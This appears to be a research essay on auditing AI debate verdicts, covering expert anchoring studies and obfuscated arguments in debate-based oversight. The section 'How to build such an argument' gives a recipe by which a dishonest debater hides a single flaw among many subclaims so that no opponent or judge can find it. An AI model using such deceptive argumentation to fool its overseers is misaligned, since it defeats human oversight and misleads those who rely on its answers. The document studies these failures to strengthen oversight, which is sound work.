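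Experts can also notice an error and still not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), teaching experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that were deliberately wrong. They caught 44% of the wrong ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the ratings that were two points off, the smallest error, and 55% of those that were four points off. Yet the experts rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the system's. An audit form should therefore record the expert's opinion of the argument separately from their final answer.

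A bad argument can lead to a correct answer. FindTheFlaws includes flawed arguments for correct conclusions. In their trial debates on mathematics olympiad problems, Elasky and colleagues saw models reach correct final answers through nonsensical intermediate steps, even on problems too recent for the models to have memorised. A blind auditor who compares only final answers would pass a verdict reached this way. That is the right decision for measuring the verdict error rate, because the verdict is correct. But if developers reward debaters for winning, they would also reward the nonsensical argument, and only someone who reads the transcript can see this.

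Reading the debate can also show an expert that the question itself is flawed. Recchia and colleagues' medical experts found questions with no good answer among the options. Elasky and colleagues ran debates on a set of programming tasks, found places in the transcripts where the official tests didn't match the written task, and used them to build a corrected version. A debater who loses on a technicality has a reason to point out that the question was unclear. A blind auditor may pick one reading of the question and never learn that the debaters used another.

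### How readers' answers change after a debate

Two experiments recorded people's answers before and after a debate, so they show how often the arguments corrected a reader's mistake. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 laypeople, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half sceptical, judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, over 448 consultancy sessions. The judges could question the debaters between rounds, which an auditor with a finished transcript can't do. The team also tested claims about climate change, but only with language models as judges.

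Among judges who started with a wrong answer, 61.5% of those with low confidence corrected themselves after reading the debate, compared with only 33.3% of those with high confidence. If experts behave similarly, reading the debate will correct a larger share of their low-confidence mistakes than of their high-confidence ones. Some judges also switched from a right answer to a wrong one, so the overall gain is smaller than these figures suggest.

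Carro and colleagues found a larger improvement among laypeople, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 of 92 people). Consultancy again brought no gain: accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Having an opponent therefore seems to matter in both experiments, and an auditor who read only the winning debater's speeches might lose most of the benefit.

The language models that Carro and colleagues used as judges had mixed results. When the team didn't instruct them to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a drop that could be due to chance), and that of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing. An expert auditor may be closer to the two larger models than to the laypeople in starting accuracy. Someone who is already right 85% of the time has few mistakes for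 the debate to correct and many right answers that it could change to wrong ones.

The laypeople in both experiments had little chance to work on the question before the debate began, so their improvement of 7 to 16 percentage points is a poor guide to how much a physicist would gain from reading the debate after working on the problem for an hour.

### How much of the transcript does an auditor need?

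Long debates take time to read, and most of their value may lie near the beginning. Elasky and colleagues tested debate as a source of reward labels, the correct-or-incorrect judgements that developers use to train a model. One model answered a programming or logic task, a copy of it acted as critic and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The team scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance at identifying correct answers and at identifying incorrect ones.

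Debate beat consultancy on three of the five pairs of models, by about 14 to 16 percentage points. On one of these pairs, the advantage shrank to 7 points when the team gave the judge simpler instructions. On the other two pairs, debate made no difference. Where debate helped, the judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected correct ones about as often.

The whole gain came from the critic's opening speech. Judges who saw only the proposed answer and that speech did as well as judges who saw the full debate, and the two groups gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming tasks, adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap left by the absence of a critic.

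An organiser could take this as a reason to show auditors only the answers and opening objections, with the rest available on request, to save reading time and reduce exposure to rhetoric. But the replies in this experiment had few false objections to correct, because the critics rarely invented objections and mostly erred by failing to object to a wrong answer. False objections should be more common in a debate where each side must attack the other, and a reply may be the only place where the auditor learns what is wrong with one. In the satellite debate, the point about the spiral came in a reply. An auditor should therefore read on whenever an objection seems decisive but is hard to check.

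It also matters whether the reader tests the objection. On the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's speech without testing it. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts that the team reviewed under consultancy, but in only 31% under debate. In one case, the critic correctly noted that a program failed when its input was zero. In its table of checks, the judge credited the program with a special rule for zero that the code didn't have, then dismissed the objection with high confidence. Human experts may be more careful, but an audit form could still have them show how they checked the decisive objection.

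### Does checking save time?

No published experiment appears to have timed experts on the same debate question with and without the transcript. The closest figures come from *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of tasks from real occupations. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports that an expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to grade a finished piece of work, or 27% as long. Even if a model produced the work instantly, an expert who reviewed all of it could be at most 3.7 times as fast as one who did the task from scratch.

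If that ratio held for the research tasks in the safety case sketch, an audit would take about 1.4 to 4 working days instead of 5 to 15. It may not hold, because graders decide whether a piece of work is good enough and don't have to settle a dispute between two debaters who are both trying to win.

The time saving is small or absent on shorter questions. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, graduates answered reading questions somewhat faster after seeing other people's work, but took as long on mathematics as when they worked alone. Saunders and colleagues' labellers didn't save time with model critiques either, because they used the time to write down more flaws. Recchia and colleagues' experts spent about 29 minutes on each medical question, almost twice the 15 minutes budgeted for a blind expert check in GPQA, though the questions were different.

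Objections also take time to assess. The scientists who worked with Kim and colleagues spent 469 hours on their 2,960 criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes each. At that pace, a debate with ten objections would take an expert more than an hour and a half.

The saving should be greatest on problems that an expert has almost no hope of solving alone. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes how researchers used AI models to settle a nearly 15-year-old open question about a machine learning algorithm. Reviewing the argument took them longer than producing it with the models, mostly because the models' write-up had gaps and ambiguities. They still judged the review to be far less work than finding a proof from scratch.

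## What does an argument with a hidden flaw do to each kind of auditor?

An opponent's objection helps an expert reader by identifying a step worth checking. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater can find the flaw, so the opponent can't identify the step that contains it. A blind auditor never sees the argument. An exposed auditor looks for the flaw, probably doesn't find it, and then has to decide whether that failure is evidence that the argument is sound.

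### The physics debates

Researchers ran into the problem in late 2019, when a team at OpenAI had people who understood a set of short, tricky physics questions debate them before judges who did not. One question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that they wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often dodge questions and steer attention away from weak points. The team therefore made the debaters narrow their dispute, round by round, to one small claim that decided the debate. If a debater couldn't show a flaw in an argument, the rules treated it as correct.

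That rule caused trouble in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes, who was playing both sides, believed that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe would have higher pressure and so squirt water farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the mistake.

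### How to build such an argument

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), give a general recipe:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say, and be strong enough to support your answer.
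3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend each of those two claims in the same way, and keep going.

A version in formal logic shows why the opponent can't find the flaw. To defend a false statement *F*, the debater picks a statement *A* that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". The first claim is false if *A* is false, and the second is false if *A* is true, so exactly one is false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether *A* is true can't tell which. The debater then splits each claim again with a new statement. After six rounds there are 64 claims, of which exactly one is false, and as far as the opponent can tell, each has a 1 in 64 chance of being that one.

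A debater can be certain that an opponent's conclusion is false without being able to find the flaw in the argument. For example, a primality test can show that a huge number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who insists that the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and deny that any range contains one. The honest debater knows that at least one denial is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work in practice, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. They found no such warning sign to alert a judge in the physics arguments.

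A judge can't reject every long argument that might hide a flaw, because honest arguments can be just as long. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out an honest answer to one of the physics questions, they had about 30 claims before they were halfway through. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single small claim. The honest debater may have reached the answer through intuition built up over many problems, and must replace it with a longer argument that a layperson can follow. A dishonest opponent can then reply that there is an error somewhere but no one can say where, which is what an honest opponent would say about an obfuscated argument.

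An expert may still sense that something is wrong. A reply in the comments on *Debate update* suggests that a physicist might distrust an argument because the approach feels messy, but be unable to justify that distrust to a judge. An auditor has no judge to persuade and could act on the suspicion. But Barnes and Christiano had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts, so we can't tell from their work how often a fresh reader would find the flaw or grow suspicious.

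### What it means to find no flaw

Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in an answer far more often than they can write an argument that would make a layperson equally confident. Experts use concepts that laypeople lack, and they trust those concepts partly because of experience. A blind auditor can use all of this knowledge. A physicist who gets the question about the pipes can answer it from the conservation of energy without thinking about Bernoulli.

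An exposed auditor knows the same physics, but conservation of energy doesn't identify the faulty step. If the audit form asks for that step, the auditor may set the knowledge aside, report no flaw and approve the verdict. Requiring auditors to name a faulty step guards against those who distrust everything, but it also discards such well-founded doubts. No published experiment appears to have measured how often experts set these doubts aside.

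Finding no flaw in an argument can be weak evidence that it is sound. Suppose the judge has accepted a 60-step argument in which exactly one step is flawed if the conclusion is false. An auditor checks 15 steps at random and has an 80% chance of noticing a flaw in a checked step. If the conclusion is false, the auditor's chance of finding the flaw is 15/60 × 0.8 = 20%.

Now suppose the auditor was 80% sure beforehand that the conclusion was false. A false conclusion would pass this check 80% of the time, and a true one would always pass. After finding nothing, the auditor's confidence that the conclusion is false should be

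(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.64 / 0.84 ≈ 76%.

Recording "no flaw found" as agreement with the verdict is therefore a mistake. Even if the auditor checked all 60 steps and found nothing, the conclusion would still have a 44% chance of being false.

Over many debates, this mistake badly distorts the error rate. Suppose an auditor is rightly 80% sure that the verdict is wrong in each of 100 such debates, and 80 of the verdicts are wrong. An auditor who rejects a verdict only after finding a flaw will catch 16 of the wrong verdicts and miss 64. An auditor who goes with the more likely answer will reject all 100, including the 20 that are correct. Averaging the auditor's probabilities gives the correct error rate of 80%, because 16 verdicts are certainly wrong and the other 84 each have a 76% chance of being wrong. An audit form should therefore have a space for a probability as well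 as for a flaw.

Finding no flaws is much stronger evidence for a conclusion if a false conclusion would require many flawed steps. If it required ten instead of one, an auditor making the same 15 checks would find at least one of them about 91% of the time. The table gives the auditor's confidence that the conclusion is false, before and after finding no flaws.

| Before checking | After, if a false conclusion needs one flaw | After, if it needs ten flaws |
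|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 27% |
| 50% | 44% | 8% |

### Questions that nobody can answer without the breakdown

Some experts will start at 50% because they have no useful knowledge of the answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher asks an AI system to search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Someone has to judge the quality of each study.

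An expert who hasn't done the review has only a general impression, and a blind audit with two candidate answers may record little more than a guess. One expert could take weeks to repeat the whole review. With the transcript, the expert can see which studies the debaters included and check the disputed decisions.

Breaking the question into parts also creates places to hide a flaw. A debater who doesn't know whether some of the studies are sound may fill in answers anyway. If one answer is wrong and the opponent doesn't know which, the opponent can't help the auditor choose what to check. Reading the debate is then better than guessing only if the conclusion doesn't depend on judging every study correctly.

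*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar case. A claim counts as true if most of the papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose a debater lists two-thirds of the papers as meeting both conditions. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the listed papers don't belong there, and eight random checks will find one of them about 90% of the time. But if the debater lists only 50 of 99 papers, a single false entry is enough to overturn the claim, and eight checks would find it only 16% of the time. Before deciding how many steps of an argument to check, an auditor should work out how many would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be false.

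### Protocols that penalise hidden flaws

Newer debate rules hold debaters responsible for the fragility of the arguments they build. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. A human judges the last claim directly. The prover's reward grows with the error in the estimates, but only if the prover correctly predicts the direction of the error.

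Suppose the prover hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither debater knows where it is. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so the prover has almost nothing to gain and the estimator wins without finding the flaw.

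Some correct arguments lose too. If a conclusion needs all 60 steps to be true, an estimator who gives each step a 98% chance, independently of the others, gives the conclusion only a 30% chance. Each estimate is nearly right, so the prover can't gain much by challenging one. To win reliably, an honest prover needs a stable argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer proof checker could handle mathematical proofs, which depend on every step. Their guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions. Li and colleagues extend it to each question with a simpler rule that lets the opponent win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors.

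In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the protocol by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the original physics examples. The problem was always to tell honest long arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both avoids false conclusions without telling them apart. Barnes also thought the honest physics debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence, which would have made their arguments more stable.

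It is also unclear how well the protocol works in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play prover and estimator on reading questions. The estimators didn't learn to give reliable probabilities, and the provers often produced subclaims that had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou didn't test arguments with hidden flaws, and much stronger models might learn the protocol better.

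### What the auditor should record

Under these rules, a prover can lose with a correct answer, so an organiser has to decide what a loss means. If it means the answer is false, an auditor who believes the answer is true should call the verdict wrong. But Buhl and colleagues treat the protocol as returning no answer when a question has no stable argument. Under that interpretation, the auditor should record that the answer was probably right but the debate failed to establish it. Such a result makes the protocol less useful, but it shouldn't count towards the verdict error rate.

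Judges can also leave a debate undecided. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a plan in which neither side wins if neither makes a complete and convincing case. This was meant to spare judges from choosing a winner when an obfuscated argument had left the matter unclear.

An audit should count undecided debates separately. Suppose judges decide 70 of 100 debates, get 7 of them wrong, and leave 30 open. The error rate is 10% among decided debates and 7% among all debates. An organiser who reports only one of these figures could make a protocol look better by having judges leave more hard questions open. Auditors should also look at some of the undecided debates, because if an expert can answer those questions alone, the protocol leaves too many questions open.

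When a debate ends in a verdict, transcript-exposed auditors should also record on the form how many steps they checked, how they chose them, and whether a single mistake could overturn the conclusion. If an auditor has no view on the answer and has checked only a few steps of an argument that one mistake could overturn, they should enter "could not settle".

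## How strongly does a conclusion already seen pull an expert towards it?

An auditor who can't settle a question from the arguments may still know which answer the judge chose, and be tempted to lean towards it. This is sometimes sensible, because the opinion of a judge who is usually right is evidence. Anchoring means leaning further than that evidence justifies. Researchers have measured how far doctors, grant reviewers and legal experts move towards conclusions they have seen.

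### How far should an auditor move?

Suppose an auditor is 80% sure of the first of two candidate answers, which is odds of 4 to 1, and then learns that the judge picked the second. If the judge's errors are independent of the auditor's, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by (1 − *a*)/*a*, where *a* is the share of verdicts the judge gets right.

| Judge's accuracy | Auditor's confidence in the first answer after learning the verdict |
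|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 31% |

An auditor who gives up a correct answer after seeing a wrong verdict may therefore still have reasoned well. To demonstrate anchoring, an experiment has to show that experts move further towards a verdict than its source's accuracy warrants. It is also a bad sign if wrong verdicts pull experts as strongly as right ones, since the experts have evidence that should help them tell the two apart.

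Even a reasonable change of mind after seeing the judge's verdict makes an audit less independent. By the same arithmetic, an auditor should side with a judge who is right 90% of the time unless the auditor is more than 90% sure that this particular verdict is wrong. This is a good way to answer the question, but it leads the auditor to approve every wrong verdict that raised only moderate doubts. The organiser then gets the judge's opinion again instead of a second source of evidence, so an organiser who wants an independent check has a reason to prevent justified deference as well as anchoring.

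### Second opinions on skin biopsies

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial of 149 dermatopathologists, doctors who diagnose skin disease from tissue samples, which Elmore and colleagues (2022) reported in *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*. Each participant read slides from 18 biopsies of moles and melanomas and placed every case in one of five classes, from benign to invasive melanoma. At least a year later, they read the same slides again. Nobody told them the slides were the same, according to the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis*.

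In the second round, participants saw another dermatopathologist's diagnosis for a random subset of the cases. For the rest, they were told that no earlier diagnosis was available. The diagnoses were real, but the researchers always picked one that was more severe or less severe than the participant's own first reading. The cases without an earlier diagnosis served as a control, because doctors often change their diagnosis when they look at a slide again.

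The participants gave 5,322 readings. They were 1.52 times as likely to raise the severity of their diagnosis after seeing a more severe one as when they saw none (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73). They were 1.38 times as likely to lower it after seeing a less severe one (1.19 to 1.59). If they would have raised the severity in 20 out of 100 readings without seeing another diagnosis, they would raise it in about 30 after seeing a more severe one.

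Participants were also pulled towards earlier diagnoses that were wrong. When a participant's first reading was correct, any different diagnosis the researchers supplied had to be wrong. MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* reports that in these cases, more severe diagnoses multiplied the rate of upward changes by 1.96, and less severe diagnoses multiplied the rate of downward changes by 1.37. When the first reading was wrong, the figures were 1.46 and 1.32.

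The gap between 1.96 and 1.46 could be due to chance. Participants who were right the first time may also have had a lower baseline rate of upward changes, so the same absolute increase would produce a larger ratio. But there is no sign in the figures that participants resisted wrong diagnoses better than other diagnoses, even with the slide in front of them.

Whether they moved further than they should have depends on how reliable a colleague's diagnosis is. In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019), 187 pathologists read biopsies of the same kind and put 47.9% of cases in a different class from the one a panel of three specialists had agreed on. A diagnosis from one such pathologist deserves some weight, but not a great deal.

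Most of these errors were in the mild direction, with 41.6% of readings too mild and only 6.3% too severe. If a colleague's diagnosis is milder than one's own, the colleague has probably underestimated the disease, so there is seldom a good reason to revise one's own diagnosis downward. The downward pull in the trial by Elmore and colleagues therefore looks more like anchoring than the upward pull does. The comparison is rough, because most of the 187 pathologists had no specialist training in skin pathology. The participants in the trial also had no way of knowing these error rates.

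The participants also didn't know that the researchers had picked diagnoses to conflict with the participants' own. Two conflicting diagnoses can't both be right, so the diagnoses in the trial must have been wrong more often than a random colleague's would be. The trial is a fair measure of how strongly a conflicting opinion influences an expert, but it overstates the harm that second opinions do in ordinary practice.

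Experts don't reliably know whether a first opinion influences them. Before the trial, 31% of the participants said that first opinions did not influence them at all. MDedge reports that seeing a more severe diagnosis still multiplied this group's rate of upward changes by 1.29, compared with 1.64 for those who admitted to some influence. That difference could be due to chance, and the pull towards less severe diagnoses was almost the same in both groups. An organiser therefore shouldn't reveal the verdict to auditors just because they say they can ignore it.

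Some of the pull may be social. Elmore told The Medical Republic, in *Should doctors be blinded to first opinions?*, that doctors who know the first diagnosis want to support the colleague who made it and avoid upsetting them. An auditor is unlikely to feel this way about a language model judge, but might about a human judge from the same organisation. Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, suggested that the effects were also large because the slides were very hard to diagnose. This reason does apply to debates on hard questions.

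### When the earlier opinion is usually right

If the earlier opinion is about as good as the reader's own, the pull can help as often as it hurts. *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions* (Kerr, Longton and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of getting three opinions on 100 skin biopsies. In one, three dermatopathologists read each biopsy independently. In the other, the second reader saw the first diagnosis and the third saw both earlier ones. The researchers did not select diagnoses to conflict with anyone's view. With both methods, the final diagnosis was the majority opinion, or the middle one if all three differed.

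| | Independent readers | Readers in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis correct | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three readers agreed | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three agreed, among wrong final diagnoses | 19.0% | 29.9% |
| All three gave different diagnoses | 9.4% | 4.6% |

A single reader was right 65.3% of the time, so both methods helped by about the same amount. The sequence did slightly better, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Seeing an earlier diagnosis must have led some readers to a wrong answer and kept others from giving one.

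The sequence did make agreement less informative. At least one reader dissented from 81% of the wrong final diagnoses when the readers were independent, but from only 70% in the sequence, so an organiser using dissent as a warning would miss more errors. Based on the numbers in the table, a unanimous diagnosis was wrong about 12% of the time with independent readers and about 15% of the time in the sequence. Seven of the 16 sequences put one invasive melanoma, which belonged in the most severe class, at least two classes too low, and in two of those seven all three readers agreed.

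Third readers were also about half a point more confident, on a six-point scale, when their diagnosis matched both earlier ones. This is partly reasonable, since agreement between good readers is evidence. But a reader who has followed two colleagues can't count the resulting agreement as confirmation. The same problem would arise if an organiser showed a second auditor the first auditor's conclusion along with the verdict, then treated three matching answers as three independent opinions.

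### Breast screening

The readers in these two experiments knew they were taking part in research, whereas data from English breast screening show what experts do in their daily work. Two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. At some centres the second reader can see the first reader's decision, while at others the computer system hides it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two arrangements in records of 1,119,191 women.

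When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, second readers also recalled her 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% of the time if they could not. When the first reader had not recalled her, second readers did so 2.3% of the time either way. The first reader's decision seemed to influence second readers only when it was to recall the woman.

The comparison between centres was not randomised, however. Most centres used one arrangement for nearly all their readings, and those that hid the first reader's decision from the second may have had more experienced staff or served different populations. First readers provide a check, because they decide before there is a second opinion to see. They recalled 5.09% of women when the second reader would not see their decision and 5.35% when the second reader would. That gap of 0.26 percentage points can't come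 from following a colleague. The gap for second readers was 0.45 points, so differences between centres could account for more than half of it. First readers may also have been more willing to recall women when they knew a colleague would see their decision.

These differences don't explain the second readers' results as easily. If readers at the centres that hid decisions were less inclined to recall women, they should also have recalled fewer of those whom the first reader had passed, and they did not. First readers at these centres recalled fewer women, so the women they did recall probably had more suspicious mammograms, which should have made the second reader more likely to agree. A pull of about five points is plausible, but a randomised trial might find a different figure.

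Screening detected about 82% of cancers whether the first reader's decision was hidden or visible, so the extra agreement did not help find more. This figure counts cancers that appeared within three years as missed. But 22.1% of the women recalled had cancer when the decision was hidden, compared with 20.6% when it was visible. In England, a third reader or a group settles disagreements, so a case may never reach them if the second reader goes along with the first. Audits can lose the same safeguard if an organiser sends a case to a third expert only when the auditor disagrees with the verdict.

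In a Dutch programme that Cooper and colleagues discuss, screeners alternated monthly between hiding the first reader's decision from the second reader and showing it, so differences between centres are a less likely explanation for the results. Hiding the decision raised the share of cancers detected from 76% to 83%, and the share of healthy women sent for further tests from 2.2% to 2.6%. Because the programme referred every woman whom either reader flagged, seeing the first decision probably led some second readers to pass women they would otherwise have flagged. Cooper and colleagues did not find this effect in England, so the two studies conflict on whether "nothing suspicious" pulls a second reader as "recall" does. This matters for audits because approving a correct-looking verdict is more like passing a mammogram than recalling a woman for tests.

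### Scores from other reviewers

In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues tested how grant reviewers respond to a conflicting opinion after committing to their own. They asked medical school faculty to score 47 research proposals, then showed most of them a range of scores that supposedly came from other reviewers. The team had invented these scores and set the whole range either above or below the reviewer's own score.

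Reviewers changed their score in 47.1% of these reviews. In 30 control reviews, where reviewers could revise their score but saw no others, nobody did. All but one of the changes went towards the invented scores, usually by a single point on an eight-point scale. Even so, in one calculation, only two of six winning proposals would have kept their place if the team had used the revised scores.

The invented scores contained no information about the proposals, but the reviewers didn't know that. If they believed the scores were real and the other reviewers were about as competent as they were, they should nearly always have moved at least a little. Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that, by this standard, the reviewers gave the other opinions too little weight, even though they followed the worthless scores almost half the time. Earlier experiments had often found that novices also give others'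 opinions too little weight.

Politeness is an unlikely explanation, because everyone was anonymous. Reviewers changed their scores about as often when the others were described as life scientists in a similar area (46.5% of cases) as when they were described as data scientists (47.2%). Their own first score mattered more. Reviewers who had given a very high score lowered it 64% of the time, while those who had given a very low score raised it only 24% of the time. An auditor who has already found a serious fault may likewise be harder to sway than one who has found none.

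Ibuka and Nakajima (2026), in *Physicians’ Responses to Other Physicians’ Online Drug Reviews*, ran an experiment in an online community where physicians rate and comment on drugs. Physicians who saw others' evaluations moved closer to those ratings than a standard model of rational learning allows, and many matched the rating they had seen exactly. Someone who combines two opinions should usually end up between them, so an exact match suggests that the physician gave their own opinion no weight.

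Physicians with more experience of prescribing a drug were only slightly less affected, and labels describing the source's authority had little effect. Written comments were influenced less than ratings, and mainly among physicians who had less experience or whose comments had differed most from the ones they saw. Ibuka and Nakajima suggest that rewriting a comment takes more effort than changing a number. An auditor who has to write a justification may therefore be less likely to copy the verdict than one who only ticks a box. The result may not fully carry over to audits, because drug ratings, unlike physics questions, have no correct answer.

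The grant reviewers recorded their own scores before seeing anyone else's, while the dermatopathologists saw the earlier diagnosis before giving their second reading. That may help explain why the grant reviewers seemed stubborn, but the tasks differ too much to be sure. Experiments on AI advice more directly compare judging before seeing the advice with judging after.

Laypeople can also be swayed by seeing a rating before giving their own. The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias* summarises an experiment on a social news site in which planted positive ratings raised final ratings by 25% on average, while users tended to correct planted negative ones. The favourable opinion had the lasting effect here, whereas the alarm did among the English mammogram readers. Which kind of opinion sways people more seems to depend on the task, so an organiser can't determine from these experiments whether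 "this verdict is right" would influence an expert more than "this verdict is wrong".

### When an explanation implies the conclusion

Hiding a conclusion may not help much if the remaining material gives it away. In *Closing the Loop*, Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) asked people to decide whether 200 Instagram posts were sponsored. Some saw only the caption, while others also saw a short explanation by ChatGPT that pointed out clues such as a discount code. The explanation did not include ChatGPT's answer, but readers could often infer it.

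Four of the participants were legal experts who knew the rules on social media advertising. The majority label of the two who worked without explanations matched ChatGPT's answer on 77.5% of posts, compared with 92% for the two who saw explanations. The experts with explanations also agreed with each other more often (83% of posts compared with 76.5%) and called more posts sponsored (66.5% compared with 57.3%).

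None of this shows that the explanations made the experts more accurate. Bertaglia and colleagues had no independent answer key for most of the posts, and they warn that people can agree because they consistently apply the wrong judgement. They had also instructed ChatGPT to favour "sponsored" when in doubt, so that it would catch more hidden advertising. The experts who saw its explanations may have picked up this leaning, or they may have noticed real clues that the others overlooked.

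Each group had only two experts, and no one was in both, so the gap could reflect differences between the people and not the effect of the explanations. Four participants who were not legal experts avoided this problem by labelling the posts both with and without explanations. Their agreement with ChatGPT rose from 78.5% to 87% when they saw the explanations, although they called only slightly more posts sponsored. They may have remembered some posts, but the shift suggests that an explanation can pull people towards an answer it never states.

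In a survey afterwards, seven of the eight people who had seen explanations said that these made them more confident. All eight found the highlighted words and phrases helpful, but only three found the reasoning helpful. If auditors become more confident and agree more often after reading transcripts, an organiser without an answer key can't tell from this alone whether the debates helped them or whether they all followed the same persuasive speech.

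### Two opposing answers and a verdict

In most of these experiments, experts saw either one conclusion or several that agreed. An auditor who reads a debate sees two opposing answers, each defended by a debater. If neither answer has more authority, their pulls should at least partly cancel. Some of the third readers in Kerr and colleagues' sequence also saw two conflicting diagnoses, but without arguments for either.

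Revealing the verdict upsets this balance because it adds the judge's support to one of the answers. The auditor is then in much the same position as a dermatopathologist who knows the first diagnosis. Telling auditors that the judge was a small, weak model may do little to make them discount its verdict, since neither the grant reviewers nor the physicians paid much attention to who had supplied the opinion.

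An auditor who isn't shown the verdict loses almost no useful information. Ruifeng Guo, a Mayo Clinic pathologist who commented on the trial by Elmore and colleagues for MDedge, objected that a first report may contain critical information that the second doctor needs. In a debate, such information is in the transcript, and the bare verdict adds no facts or reasoning to it. If a judge has written something useful about the question, the organiser can withhold it until the auditor has recorded an answer.

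An auditor may still guess who won, even if the organiser has removed the judge's comments. The way the organiser chose the sample can reveal the winner, for instance if the auditor knows that every case in it is a suspected error. An auditor who knows that the judge is usually right might also assume that the more convincing debater won, then count the same speech twice by treating that guess as further support for that debater's answer.

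Seeing the two candidate answers can anchor an auditor to that pair, even without a verdict. Kerr and colleagues suggest that readers who know an earlier diagnosis may try to confirm it instead of considering the full range of possibilities. An auditor given two answers may similarly fail to notice that both are wrong. This is a reason to show auditors only the question for some of the sample.

Hiding the verdict probably removes most of the anchoring on the judge's decision, but the arguments can still persuade an auditor of a wrong answer, whether or not the judge accepted it. No experiment appears to have separated these two effects in a debate audit. An organiser could do so by giving all the auditors transcripts and revealing the verdict to a random half of them. Any difference beyond chance in how often the two groups agree with the verdict would be due to seeing it. If about 80% of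 auditors agree with the verdict without seeing it, reliably detecting a pull of 10 percentage points would take roughly 250 audits in each group. Detecting a pull of 5 points, like the one in English breast screening, would take about 1,000 in each group.

The organiser should include questions with known answers and analyse right and wrong verdicts separately. Suppose 85% of verdicts are right, and revealing them makes auditors 10 percentage points more likely to agree with right and wrong verdicts alike. The auditors' own accuracy would rise by 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 10 = 7 points, so revealing the verdicts would look like an improvement. But the share of wrong verdicts they miss would also rise by 10 points, and the audit is meant to find those verdicts.

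## How often do the arguments talk a reader into a wrong answer?

The debate speeches can mislead an auditor even if the auditor doesn't know the verdict. A pathologist who reads a colleague's diagnosis gets an honest opinion, but a debater writes to win. A debater defending a wrong answer will pick the facts that support it, leave out those that don't, and make the conclusion sound as natural as possible.

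When a verdict is wrong, the transcript has usually misled the judge. An exposed auditor reads the same transcript, with the same omissions, and so tends to make the same errors. A blind auditor may share the judge's misconceptions about the subject but can't pick up new ones from a debater. An exposed auditor is protected mainly by the misleading debater's opponent, who has a reason to point out what is wrong or missing.

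### How much an opponent helps

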